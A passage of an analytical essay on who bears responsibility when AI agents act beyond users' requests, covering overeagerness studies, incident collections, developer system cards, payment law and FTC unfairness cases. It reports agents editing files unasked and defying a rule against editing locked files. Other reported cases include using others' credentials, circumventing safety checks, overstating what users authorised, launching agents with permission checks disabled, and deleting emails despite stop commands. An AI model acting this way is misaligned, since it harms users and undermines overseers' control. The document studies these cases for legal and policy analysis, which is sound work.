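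Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, assigns responsibility by position in the chain, without using experiments. Under this scheme, the model is responsible for its reply, the company that integrates it is responsible for acting on that reply, and the user has final responsibility for using the whole arrangement. The method is quick, and Burgess is right that a framework can refuse what a model proposes. But it gives the same answer for GLM-5 in both products, despite the sevenfold difference. It also puts a heavy burden on users, who usually can't see the model's proposals, let alone reject them.

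### Changing the model

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, compared three models while keeping almost everything else the same. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had each model continue from the same points with the same product instructions. Another AI model played the user for up to three more exchanges.

In one version, the user asked questions such as "why is this slow?" but never requested a change. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, edited, created or deleted files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible something would be, DeepSeek built it and replied that it was fully feasible. Something very similar happened to Fowler, who received a delivery after asking about a price.

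These figures include some trivial edits. A person who checked ten of the sessions disagreed with the automated judge on three, where the agent had edited only comments or documents. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Lim and Neo put the judge's precision at 0.55, so a stricter reader might accept only about half of the flagged cases. They kept the broader count because their rule covered any edit made while answering a question. That seems fair, since a comment nobody asked for is still an unrequested change, even if it is too minor to justify a lawsuit.

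In another version of the test, the computer had locked a file against editing. Each of the three models changed the file, or got the same result another way, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. A model might reasonably treat such a lock as a fault to repair, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

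This is about as clear as attribution to the model gets, because the sessions, the product instructions and the express prohibition were all the same, and only Kimi K3 ignored the prohibition. The result doesn't show that Kimi K3 is the most overeager model in general, though. DeepSeek was the most likely to use a colleague's login details, GPT-5.6 Terra overstepped most often on the locked file before the rule appeared, and the average severity for all three was around 1.5 on a ten-point scale.

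Most of these tests focus on whether the user asked for a change, not on whether the task needed it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured whether changes were needed in 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all in one product, GitHub Copilot CLI. They divided the finished work from each run into small blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded.

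On the better-known of the two sets of tasks, 11% of the code blocks in an average piece of AI work were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks that were tested, 89% changed how the program behaved. Human developers also added code that the tasks didn't require. By the same measure, about 14% of their blocks were unneeded, although a stricter check put their share below the AI's.

Goel and colleagues also traced each unneeded block of code to the step where the agent wrote it. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix, and very little was left over from debugging, so a product that only deleted temporary files at the end would miss most of it. The amount also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34.

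The researchers then asked the models to review their own work and justify each part. When a model withdrew a block of code, the block was unneeded about two times in three, but the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. This is another reason not to rely on an agent's explanation of an incident. It is still worth asking an agent whether it changed anything it didn't need to, but a "no" is weak evidence that it didn't.

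Removing blocks one by one works well for code because tests can check the result. For Maya, the equivalent would be to leave out the cancellation and check whether she still had a dentist appointment on Thursday. She would, which shows that the cancellation was unnecessary but not whether she authorised it.

### What a count of incidents can show

Collections of incidents show what has gone wrong for real people, while experiments measure how agents behave under chosen conditions. Wang and colleagues assembled the largest collection relevant here, with 695 incidents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, for agent products and related terms, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the news reports behind each candidate and dropped 255 that didn't involve a real agent, an actual failure, or a breakdown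 between an agent and a person.

They sorted the rest into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. Boundary violations were the most common, at 261, but 170 of those involved systems with little autonomy, where a person took part at every step. In one, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The other 91 involved an agent taking the lead, as Operator did.

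The counts of 261 and 91 don't measure how often agents overstep, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period. Publicity also distorts the sample. A journalist's $31 egg purchase reached a database because he writes for a newspaper, while most people who lose $31 probably complain to customer service or give up. The researchers also checked 280 of the records they had set aside and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests they missed more than 200 cases overall.

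The records are also poor evidence of what caused a failure. According to Wang and colleagues, neither database includes how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint. An investigator needs these facts to tell a model's mistake from a missing safeguard. The collection does establish that these failures happen outside laboratories, occur in many products, and follow repeated patterns.

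### What developers have admitted

AI developers have published similar findings about their own models, mostly in system cards, and Lim and Neo quote several. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes gone "beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". Anthropic described "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" by Claude Mythos 5 while pursuing a user's goal. Moonshot, in a blog post about Kimi K3, admitted to "excessive proactiveness" and said the model could make unexpected decisions when a user's intent was ambiguous.

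Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety checks or broken permission controls, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". In some very rare cases, the model started other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints.

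These statements bear on foreseeability, which in a negligence claim means whether a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm. A developer that has described its model exceeding a user's authorisation can't easily claim later that nobody could have anticipated it. The same goes for a product builder that chose the model after the card came out. It seems reasonable to expect builders, as professional customers, to read the safety document for their product's main component, and much less reasonable to expect that of Maya.

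Anthropic found these cases because it was looking for them, so its admission doesn't prove carelessness. A rule that punished disclosure would mainly lead developers to look less hard. Whether a rate below 0.01% shows the problem is under control, as Anthropic could argue, depends on what counts as a completion. If it is a single model response, an agent might need a hundred of them for one job, and a rate of one in 10,000 could then affect as many as one job in a hundred. The figure also covers only what the monitors noticed during use inside the company.

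An admission is also stronger evidence when it closely matches the incident. OpenAI's example involved an agent that copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job. This shows that the company knew its model might exceed its authority to finish a task. It's weaker evidence that the company should have expected an unwanted grocery order. Operator's 92% confirmation rate in OpenAI's pre-launch tests is much stronger evidence of that.

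### From code to shopping and email

All the experiments in this section used coding agents. Researchers like them because a test can inspect every file afterwards, and because destroying a copy of a project does no harm. Shopping agents are harder to study this way because somebody has to build a fake shop, and what the request covers may depend on the customer's taste or budget, which no fixed rule can score.

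Some of the findings probably carry over to consumer agents. Treating a question as an instruction is a misunderstanding of language, and there is no obvious reason it would happen only in coding. Cleaning up files is much the same job on a family computer as on a programmer's. The incident collection also includes examples well outside programming. Wang and colleagues describe an AI alignment director at Meta who watched an agent delete her Gmail messages in bulk and ignore her commands to stop. She lost more than 200 emails before she could reach her computer and shut it down.

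The percentages for coding agents may not hold for shopping agents. Coding agents often have wide access to a machine, and their users are more likely to know what a permission setting does. A shopping agent usually has fewer ways to go wrong, but it can spend money. A shop or bank may also step in when it makes a mistake, a check that is missing when an agent changes a folder of files. Operator's 92% comes from something closer to consumer use, but it measures how often the agent asked when it should have, not how often it did something nobody wanted or whether users read the question before clicking yes.

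Nearly all the benchmark scenarios were also designed to induce faults, because a test in which nothing goes wrong can't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. SNARE's 19.51% is therefore not the chance that a consumer will have trouble each time they ask for help. The rates apply only to the versions tested, and some of the models in the two May benchmarks are already well behind the current ones. For a company defending a claim, or a customer bringing one, repeated runs of the actual task on the version that caused the loss are much better evidence than any published average.

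## Unrequested purchases and payments

Someone in Fowler's position is more likely to ask for a refund than to run 90 tests over $31.43. The refund could come from Instacart, which took the order, the bank that issued his credit card, or OpenAI, which built the agent. Instacart and the bank need to know whether the order and the payment count as his, but they don't need to know whether the model or the framework failed.

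Contacting Instacart is the quickest option. If nobody has packed the eggs yet, cancelling may solve the problem. Once they are on their way, Instacart has a good defense against any legal claim, since the order came from his account and looked like his others. It might refund him anyway to keep a customer.

OpenAI admitted the mistake, but US payments law doesn't settle what the builder of an agent owes its user. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin, such disputes fall to the common law, and each depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for US retail banks, describes a symposium held in autumn 2025. Participants doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against builders, because of the cost and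 because the terms of most online tools rule out class actions.

That leaves the bank, and here the answer depends on whether the saved card was a debit card or a credit card.

### If he had saved a debit card

If Fowler's card had been a debit card rather than a credit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, known as Regulation E, would have applied. They cover debit card payments and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, and they limit the consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised when a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

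Consumers bear little or none of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if they report it promptly. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss pays at most $50. Waiting longer raises the limit to $500, and after 60 days from the relevant bank statement there may be no limit on further losses. If the transfer didn't involve a lost or stolen card or password, a consumer who reports it within those 60 days pays nothing. Carelessness doesn't increase what the consumer owes, and the bank must prove that the consumer authorised a disputed transfer.

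Regulation E's rules on unauthorized transfers may not protect a man who asked an AI agent for a price and got a purchase. The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer has "furnished" an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account and moving money. According to the regulation's official commentary, if a consumer gives a device to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable for the transfers until he or she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

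Holding the account holder responsible makes sense when an aunt lends her nephew a debit card and he spends more than the $20 she allowed. The bank doesn't know about the limit, while she chose to lend him the card and can ask him to repay the excess. The rule makes less sense for an AI agent, which has no money and feels no social pressure to repay her.

### Whether anyone can furnish access to software

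Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, and a person means a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so a payment it initiates looks like the consumer's own, made with a faulty tool. The bank therefore doesn't necessarily have to pay, even if the exclusion can't apply to an agent. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet also supports treating the payment as the consumer's own, although the judges were interpreting a different statute.

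The "person" may be OpenAI, the organisation that ran the browser. In that case, somebody other than Fowler initiated the payment without authority. But Fowler typed his login into that browser, so he also furnished OpenAI with access, and the official comment leaves him fully liable. An argument based on the word "person" would protect him only if OpenAI counted as a person when it initiated the payment but not when it received his login.

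His better argument is that he gave Operator his Instacart login, not his card or his banking password. If a grocery login isn't a means of access to a bank account, he furnished no access device and the exclusion doesn't apply. The bank would reply that the login could trigger a payment from the account, which is more or less what an access device does. It's hard to predict who would win. Someone who gave an agent their online banking password couldn't make this argument.

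Fowler would also have to deal with the requirement that he got no benefit. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, identifies this as a problem for consumers whose agents have bought something. The white paper has the rule backwards, as if a benefit helped the consumer's case. Fowler could say he gained nothing if he refused the eggs or offered to return them, but that would be harder to say if he had eaten them.

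Lande also raises the possibility that an agent's mistake might count as an "incorrect" transfer, a separate kind of error under Regulation E. His example is an agent that uses a debit card to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The argument seems weak if the bank sent exactly the amount the restaurant requested, because the error came before the payment.

The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled that, between user and bank, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association still lists the question as unresolved, even though its members would benefit from that answer. Goodwin is probably right about the result when someone has given away a banking password, but the association describes the law more accurately, because the commentary's only examples are people and nobody seems to have tested whether it covers software.

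### The credit card he used

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Under the official commentary, the cardholder owes nothing if someone orders over the internet with only the details printed on the card. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit.

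Apparent authority is easy to establish here, since nothing about the order looked unusual from outside. The commentary on Regulation Z also has a version of the rule about relatives and co-workers. On benefit, the white paper cites a Connecticut case of a man who was paid $25 a month to let someone else be a secondary user on his account. The court decided he had benefited and couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if a different person had run up the charges.

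Under Regulation Z, a cardholder can also dispute a charge on grounds that don't depend on authority. A charge for goods that the consumer didn't accept, or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed, is a billing error. The cardholder must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must finish within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days.

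Instacart delivered what Operator ordered, so Fowler can't say the eggs weren't as agreed, but he may be able to say he never accepted them. He has a decent claim if he contacted Instacart as soon as his phone alerted him and then refused the delivery, but probably not if he put the eggs in the fridge. Acceptance by the consumer's "designee" also counts, and a merchant might argue that Operator was Fowler's designee. That argument seems weak, because accepting goods normally means taking them after a chance to inspect them, and Operator had no chance to inspect the eggs.

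He can't use the other well-known right under Regulation Z, which lets a cardholder raise a complaint about the merchant against the card issuer. That right generally requires a purchase of more than $50, and the eggs cost $31.43.

If the billing dispute succeeds, the money normally comes from the merchant. Goodwin warns that shoppers who dislike what an agent chose will be tempted to claim a failure of acceptance or delivery, and that merchants with too many disputes risk penalties. Large merchants can pass the loss to the agent's builder by contract, but small ones often can't. So under Fowler's best legal route to a refund, a business that filled the order correctly loses the money, and OpenAI pays nothing unless it has agreed to.

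Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. The big networks promise that cardholders pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, and they have their own procedures, called chargebacks, for reversing payments. That promise doesn't cover purchases that count as authorised. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. That cover would be much more useful for an egg order, because the customer only has to show that the agent got it wrong.

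### Banks restrict agents, then rewrite their terms

In October 2026, three of the largest US banks moved to restrict outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that JPMorgan Chase would block agents from client accounts until it had built its own protective tools. Citi said it didn't allow agents to log in or make transactions on its platforms, though customers could still share read-only data through certain providers. Bank of America limited agents' access while it worked out who would be liable for payments authorised by an AI, and it wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the banks' shared position as letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

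The banks had a commercial motive as well. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year. An agent that moves idle cash into an account that pays more interest threatens the banks' profits, even when it does what the customer wants.

Banks also find it hard to keep out agents that log in with the customer's password. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected agents operating in customers' accounts. In November, several banks tried to address the problem through their contracts.

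Section H of Citi's online agreement (2026) now cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent their login anyway, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised. The customer is responsible for the agent's misreadings, its unintended actions and anything it does beyond the authority they gave it, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an action conflicts with the customer's instructions. If the login leaks from the agent to somebody else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too. Section H does not cover tools that Citi provides.

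Other banks followed or already had something similar. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, requests sent through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The May version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for a representative's actions on their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", but it defined a representative as a person. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, says that the new terms count AI agents as representatives. It also says that PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and that Citizens emailed customers that week warning that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did.

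Section H covers agents that use Citi's website or app, so it wouldn't have applied to the egg purchase even if Fowler had banked with Citi. Operator paid a shop with a saved card, without using his bank's website or app, so the relevant contract is the card agreement. Card agreements can be just as broad. Chase's makes the cardholder responsible for use by an authorised user "or anyone else that you permit to use your account".

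### How far the ban on waivers limits these terms

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bans agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. As Benton explains, a bank also can't use a contract to make consumers pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows.

The better view is that the regulation's definition decides which transfers are unauthorised, and the contract is only evidence of what the customer permitted. A bank can argue that its contract doesn't waive any rights, because the customer agreed in advance that the agent's transfers were authorised, so the rules on unauthorised transfers never apply. If that argument always worked, a bank could declare all transfers authorised, and customers would lose the Act's protection against unauthorised ones.

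This doesn't help the customer much when an agent simply does more than it was asked. Someone who gives an agent their banking password, and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting its transfers, probably bears the loss under the official comment. Citi's clause mostly repeats that in plainer language.

The clause also goes further than Regulation E when a customer withdraws the agent's authority. Under Regulation E, customers are not responsible for transfers the agent makes after they tell the bank that the agent's authority has ended. Wells Fargo's May agreement had a similar cut-off, which applied once the bank had a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice, but Section H has none. Anyone whose agent makes unrequested purchases or payments should therefore tell the bank that they have withdrawn its authority, as well as changing the agent's settings.

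Section H looks weakest on leaked logins. A customer who gives a password to an agent hasn't given it to the criminal who later steals it, and Regulation E doesn't let the bank hold the customer's carelessness against them. The phrase about applicable law doesn't help Citi here, because it qualifies the sentence on the agent's errors, not the one on leaks. Citi also can't override the Act by refusing to investigate, since a bank must investigate errors that customers properly report.

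The ban on waivers covers only rights under this Act. A credit card customer has to rely on the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which have their own limits on liability.

송 notes that no court or regulator appears to have ruled on how these rules apply to agents. That may change, as PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies on agents, and whether they were unfair. Albu had reported in October that regulators privately welcomed the access restrictions. These positions are compatible because a bank can have good reasons to keep agents out and still be wrong to charge customers for what agents do if they get in.

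### The same eggs in the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer agreed to it. If the payer didn't agree, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the payer authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. The directive has no equivalent of the American comment about relatives and co-workers.

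That sounds much better for a European Fowler, who consented only to a search. But the directive lets a bank and its customer agree on the form that consent takes, so his bank could argue that he consented to any payment made with the right details and security checks. The bank can also refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent in protecting their security details. It would be harsh to call it gross negligence to log in through a well-known product that invites customers to do so, but logging in through an obscure browser extension might count.

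EU law offers more useful protection before the payment goes through. For most online payments, the bank has to check two independent factors, such as a password and a phone, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. Usually the customer's phone shows the shop and the price and asks them to approve. An agent that doesn't control the phone can't give that approval. The check is similar to the confirmation prompt that Operator skipped, but the bank runs it, so a fault in the agent can't switch it off.

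Banks may skip this check for online payments of up to €30, subject to limits on how many such payments can accumulate. The egg order cost about €30. If the bank skips the check and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules once it applies. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025. Its most prominent changes give refunds to customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, and make payment companies liable when they lack proper fraud safeguards. An agent that misunderstands a request isn't committing fraud, so those changes will do little for a customer whose agent bought something they didn't ask for.

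The simplest EU remedy is the right of withdrawal under the Consumer Rights Directive. A consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods without giving a reason, so there is no need to argue about what the agent understood. The trader refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, though the consumer may have to pay to return the goods. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have also had to provide an online function for withdrawing. US law has no general right of withdrawal for online purchases.

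The right to return a purchase doesn't cover goods that deteriorate or expire rapidly, which probably includes eggs. A customer could argue that EU eggs can have a best-before date up to 28 days after laying, and that courts read exceptions to consumer rights narrowly. The shop would answer that it can't resell eggs that have spent a week in a customer's kitchen. If Operator had bought something that doesn't spoil, such as a kitchen timer, a European customer could have returned it.

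Even returning the egg timer might not get the $3 priority fee refunded, because a trader can keep the extra cost of faster delivery if the consumer expressly chose it. Fowler didn't choose it, but the shop received the selection from his account. The directive's right to withdraw also excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure bookings for a specific date, which are among the things people most want an agent to arrange.

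### Signed spending mandates

Most of these disputes are about what the user allowed, and payment companies are now trying to record that before any payment is made. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, this record is a "mandate" that the user signs with a cryptographic key so that anyone can detect later changes.

AP2 launched with three types of mandate. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If they will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which can name a product, acceptable merchants and an expiry date. A payment mandate then shows the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

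Card networks have similar schemes. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card payments. Goodwin writes that Visa's rules require a company offering agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply spending controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

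A system like this would have stopped the egg purchase. Fowler asked for a price, so he would not have signed a mandate, and a shop or bank that required one would have refused the payment. The Davos sponsorship is less clear, because Heyneman's agent committed him by agreeing to a deal, and a payment system checks only the payment.

Suppose instead that Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs, delivered, for up to $35. The $31.43 order would comply, but it would still be a bad purchase for someone who wanted the cheapest eggs and had already seen a carton for $5.99. The agent would have treated the most he was willing to spend as an amount it was free to spend. He would also be in a weaker position than if he had signed nothing, because the bank could use the mandate to prove that he authorised the payment.

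More detailed mandates would prevent only some of these cases. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the traveller set, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller would say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, but it was never written down, and nobody can write down every condition. Asking the user to approve the terms of every purchase would prevent more mistakes, but Goodwin admits that it would also make the product less attractive.

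A mandate can also record a misunderstanding. If the agent turns "find me cheap eggs" into "buy eggs for under $50", and the user approves the draft without reading it properly, the record will be authentic but won't match what the user asked for. In a dispute, the original request therefore matters as much as the signed version. Goodwin advises builders that a checkbox isn't enough, and that the record should show what the consumer reviewed as well as what they authorised.

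Goodwin notes that even if a builder follows the network's rules, a user can still claim that the platform broke its contract or exceeded its authority. This may be the only claim left for an unwanted order within the spending limit, and it depends on what a reasonable user would have expected. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks early legislation is unlikely and suggests private network rules that would bind developers as well as merchants and banks. Such rules could require the builder to refund unwanted orders like this, which neither a spending limit nor a signature does.

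For small purchases, the most useful condition may be that the goods are refundable, which the first version of AP2 let a user require. A shopper who can return an item doesn't need to prove that the agent had no authority to buy it. This only works if the payment system can return the money, and the white paper warns that agents looking for lower fees may start paying through newer systems, such as those built on cryptocurrency, that lack the refund rights people are used to having with cards.

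## Consumer protection law and redress for small losses

A customer who can't return an unwanted purchase, or get the bank to refund it, may still have a claim against the company that built the agent. If the loss is $31.43, bringing that claim will probably cost more than it recovers. Under consumer protection law, a public authority can instead act against the company on behalf of everyone affected.

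In the United States, the main authority is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and it doesn't need a new statute to cover AI agents. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under similar laws in many states.

### What makes a practice unfair

The modern test for unfairness comes from a policy statement that the FTC sent to Congress in 1980, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC has to establish all three conditions, but it doesn't have to show that the company intended harm.

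A substantial injury usually involves money. Trivial and speculative harms don't count, but under a footnote to the statement, an injury can be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people". A $6 loss that would be trivial if one person suffered it may therefore be substantial if 20,000 people each do. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count as substantial. The FTC would therefore have an easier case over the $31.43 Fowler lost on eggs than over Davidov's family photographs, although most people would much rather lose the money than the photographs.

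The FTC generally relies on buyers to avoid injury by comparing products and rejecting the bad ones. It steps in when a seller stops them from choosing freely, for instance by withholding important information. The statement acknowledges that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, or by suing afterwards, but says this may be too expensive to be practical. An agent's user could likewise avoid unwanted purchases by watching every click, but would then have little reason to use the agent.

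The FTC must also weigh the injury against the practice's benefits to consumers and consider the burdens of any remedy, including lost innovation. Commissioners have disagreed most about this weighing. With an agent, the main benefit is that it completes tasks without interrupting the user.

### The in-app purchase cases

The closest precedents involve purchases by children playing games. In January 2014 Apple settled an FTC complaint about purchases children had made in apps on their parents' accounts, generally for 99 cents to $99.99 each. According to the FTC, when a parent entered a password to approve one purchase, the child could keep buying for 15 minutes. Apple didn't tell parents this when it asked for the password, and often didn't explain that entering it would complete a purchase. One mother reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in an app called Tap Pet Hotel.

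Apple agreed to pay at least $32.5 million in refunds and to get express, informed consent before charging anyone. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) sets out the majority's reasons. Some parents had lost hundreds of dollars, and thousands of others had lost smaller amounts that added up to large sums. Many people with low charges had probably never complained. Ramirez and Brill wrote that a company with a vast customer base may not injure large numbers of people just because they are a small percentage of its customers. They also rejected a disclosure in Apple's terms and conditions as adequate notice.

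Google settled a similar case that September. Ramirez (2014), in *Opening Remarks of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez*, announced refunds of at least $19 million. Google's password box gave no information about charges and opened a 30-minute window, according to East Idaho News' *Google Will Refund Consumers $19 Million in App Charges Settlement*.

Amazon fought its case and lost on liability in April 2016. According to the FTC's summary of the ruling, the judge rejected defences that an agent's builder might also raise. Amazon argued that customers weren't injured because its refunds were generous. The judge answered that many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and that time spent seeking a refund was a further injury. Carrier Management (2016) reports that 1,573 customers asked for refunds and didn't get them. Amazon also argued that people prefer a seamless experience, and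 the judge replied that a company can offer one and still ask for consent.

When Amazon introduced a password prompt in March 2012, it applied only to charges of $20 or more, according to Mondaq. The builder of a shopping agent might set a similar limit, so that the agent asks for approval only before larger purchases. This would spare users many interruptions, but it would also concentrate unwanted purchases among the small amounts that people are least likely to notice or complain about. After the Amazon ruling, a builder can't defend such a limit just by saying that each charge was small.

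According to Hunton Andrews Kurth, the judge refused a permanent injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the conduct. Amazon began offering refunds in May 2017, and more than $70 million in charges were potentially eligible (FTC, 2017). By then the earliest of those charges were more than five years old.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Apple billed the parents and kept 30% of what they paid. OpenAI didn't bill Fowler for the eggs, and the money went to Instacart. This makes the case less like ordinary unauthorised billing, but the builder could still be liable. The Amazon ruling relied on *FTC v. Neovi*, a 2010 decision about a company whose website created and sent cheques without properly checking that users owned the accounts. Fraudsters used it to take other people's money. The Ninth Circuit held that Neovi had itself caused the injury, even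 though others committed the fraud. A builder whose software places an unwanted order seems to cause the harm at least as directly as Neovi did.

A more serious difference is that Apple's window worked the same way every time, while an agent may sometimes ask for approval and sometimes fail to ask. The FTC regulates practices, and a company will call a skipped confirmation an accident. The best answer is that releasing an agent with a known error rate is a practice, since the company decides to do it and the decision affects every customer. OpenAI launched Operator knowing its confirmation rate was 92%. Still, Ramirez and Brill said they don't expect companies "to anticipate all things that might go wrong", and Apple had received tens of thousands of complaints before the FTC acted. A builder that fixes the fault after the first few dozen complaints would be in a much better position.

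People who use agents also know more than Apple's customers did. They know that the software can act, they give it their logins, and most builders warn them that it makes mistakes. The Amazon judge thought it unreasonable to expect parents to know about in-app purchases when they were new, and the same argument for agents will get weaker as people get used to them. But a general warning doesn't help anyone avoid a particular mistake. Fowler could have known that Operator was unreliable and still had no reason to expect a delivery.

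Asking for confirmation also burdens users. A prompt from an agent interrupts the user, and may delay the task for hours if the user is asleep. Apple, by contrast, could have solved most of its problem by adding a few words to a screen that parents already saw. An argument made by Joshua Wright, the commissioner who voted against the Apple settlement, therefore fits agents better than it fitted Apple. Wright (2014), in *The Economics of Digital Consumer Protection*, accepted that some parents had suffered harm, but said they were a minuscule share of Apple's customers and that nearly everyone else used the same design without trouble. He said the unfairness test isn't strict liability, and that the FTC can't condemn a product merely because it can imagine a design that would suit some people better. In remarks reported in The Hill's *FTC Republican*, he added that changing the design would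 make the product less valuable to other users. Truth on the Market's *FTC v Amazon* (2016) similarly criticised the court's refusal in the Amazon case to count a well-designed user experience as a benefit.

The majority's view still seems right for purchases, since a typical errand involves one payment and approving it takes a few seconds. Wright's argument is stronger for files, because an agent that asked before every change to a messy folder would be more tiresome than tidying the folder by hand.

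The FTC could avoid weighing harm against offsetting benefits by calling the conduct deceptive, since, as Wright notes, deception cases don't involve this step. It would have to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. OpenAI's promise of a confirmation prompt is an obvious candidate. The company would point out that it published the 92% figure at the same time, and the FTC would reply that hardly anyone buying a shopping assistant reads its system card. A builder that had promised nothing would escape this argument, which awkwardly rewards companies that say less about their safeguards.

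### The FTC's position in 2026

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented in 2024 when the agency imposed an order on Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool would discourage innovation. The FTC vacated the order in December 2025, which Holland & Knight (2026) attributes to a lack of evidence that consumers had been harmed.

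The Rytr reversal helps the builders of agents less than it might appear to, because that case was about holding Rytr responsible for customers who used its software to deceive other people. When an agent buys something nobody asked for, the customer is the victim and hasn't misused anything. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that in Ferguson's view a provider crosses the line when it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. That test is a poor fit for a customer who only wanted to know the price of eggs. The reversal still suggests that the current FTC will want evidence of real losses, such as bank statements and complaints, before it acts against a design that merely looks risky.

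On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, Ferguson said he would resist talk of AI agents as having wills of their own. He called them tools and said, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct", as quoted in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that a company is responsible for what its agents do. However, Ferguson was talking about hacking incidents, and said audit trails showed that the agents had done what people told them to.

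His comparison is harder to apply to a consumer agent, because the person holding the hammer is arguably the consumer. It also assumes that the tool did as instructed, and Fowler's didn't. When the head flies off a hammer, people naturally turn to the manufacturer, and Ferguson's view that software can't take the blame is at least consistent with that. As Brinsa says, none of these remarks is law.

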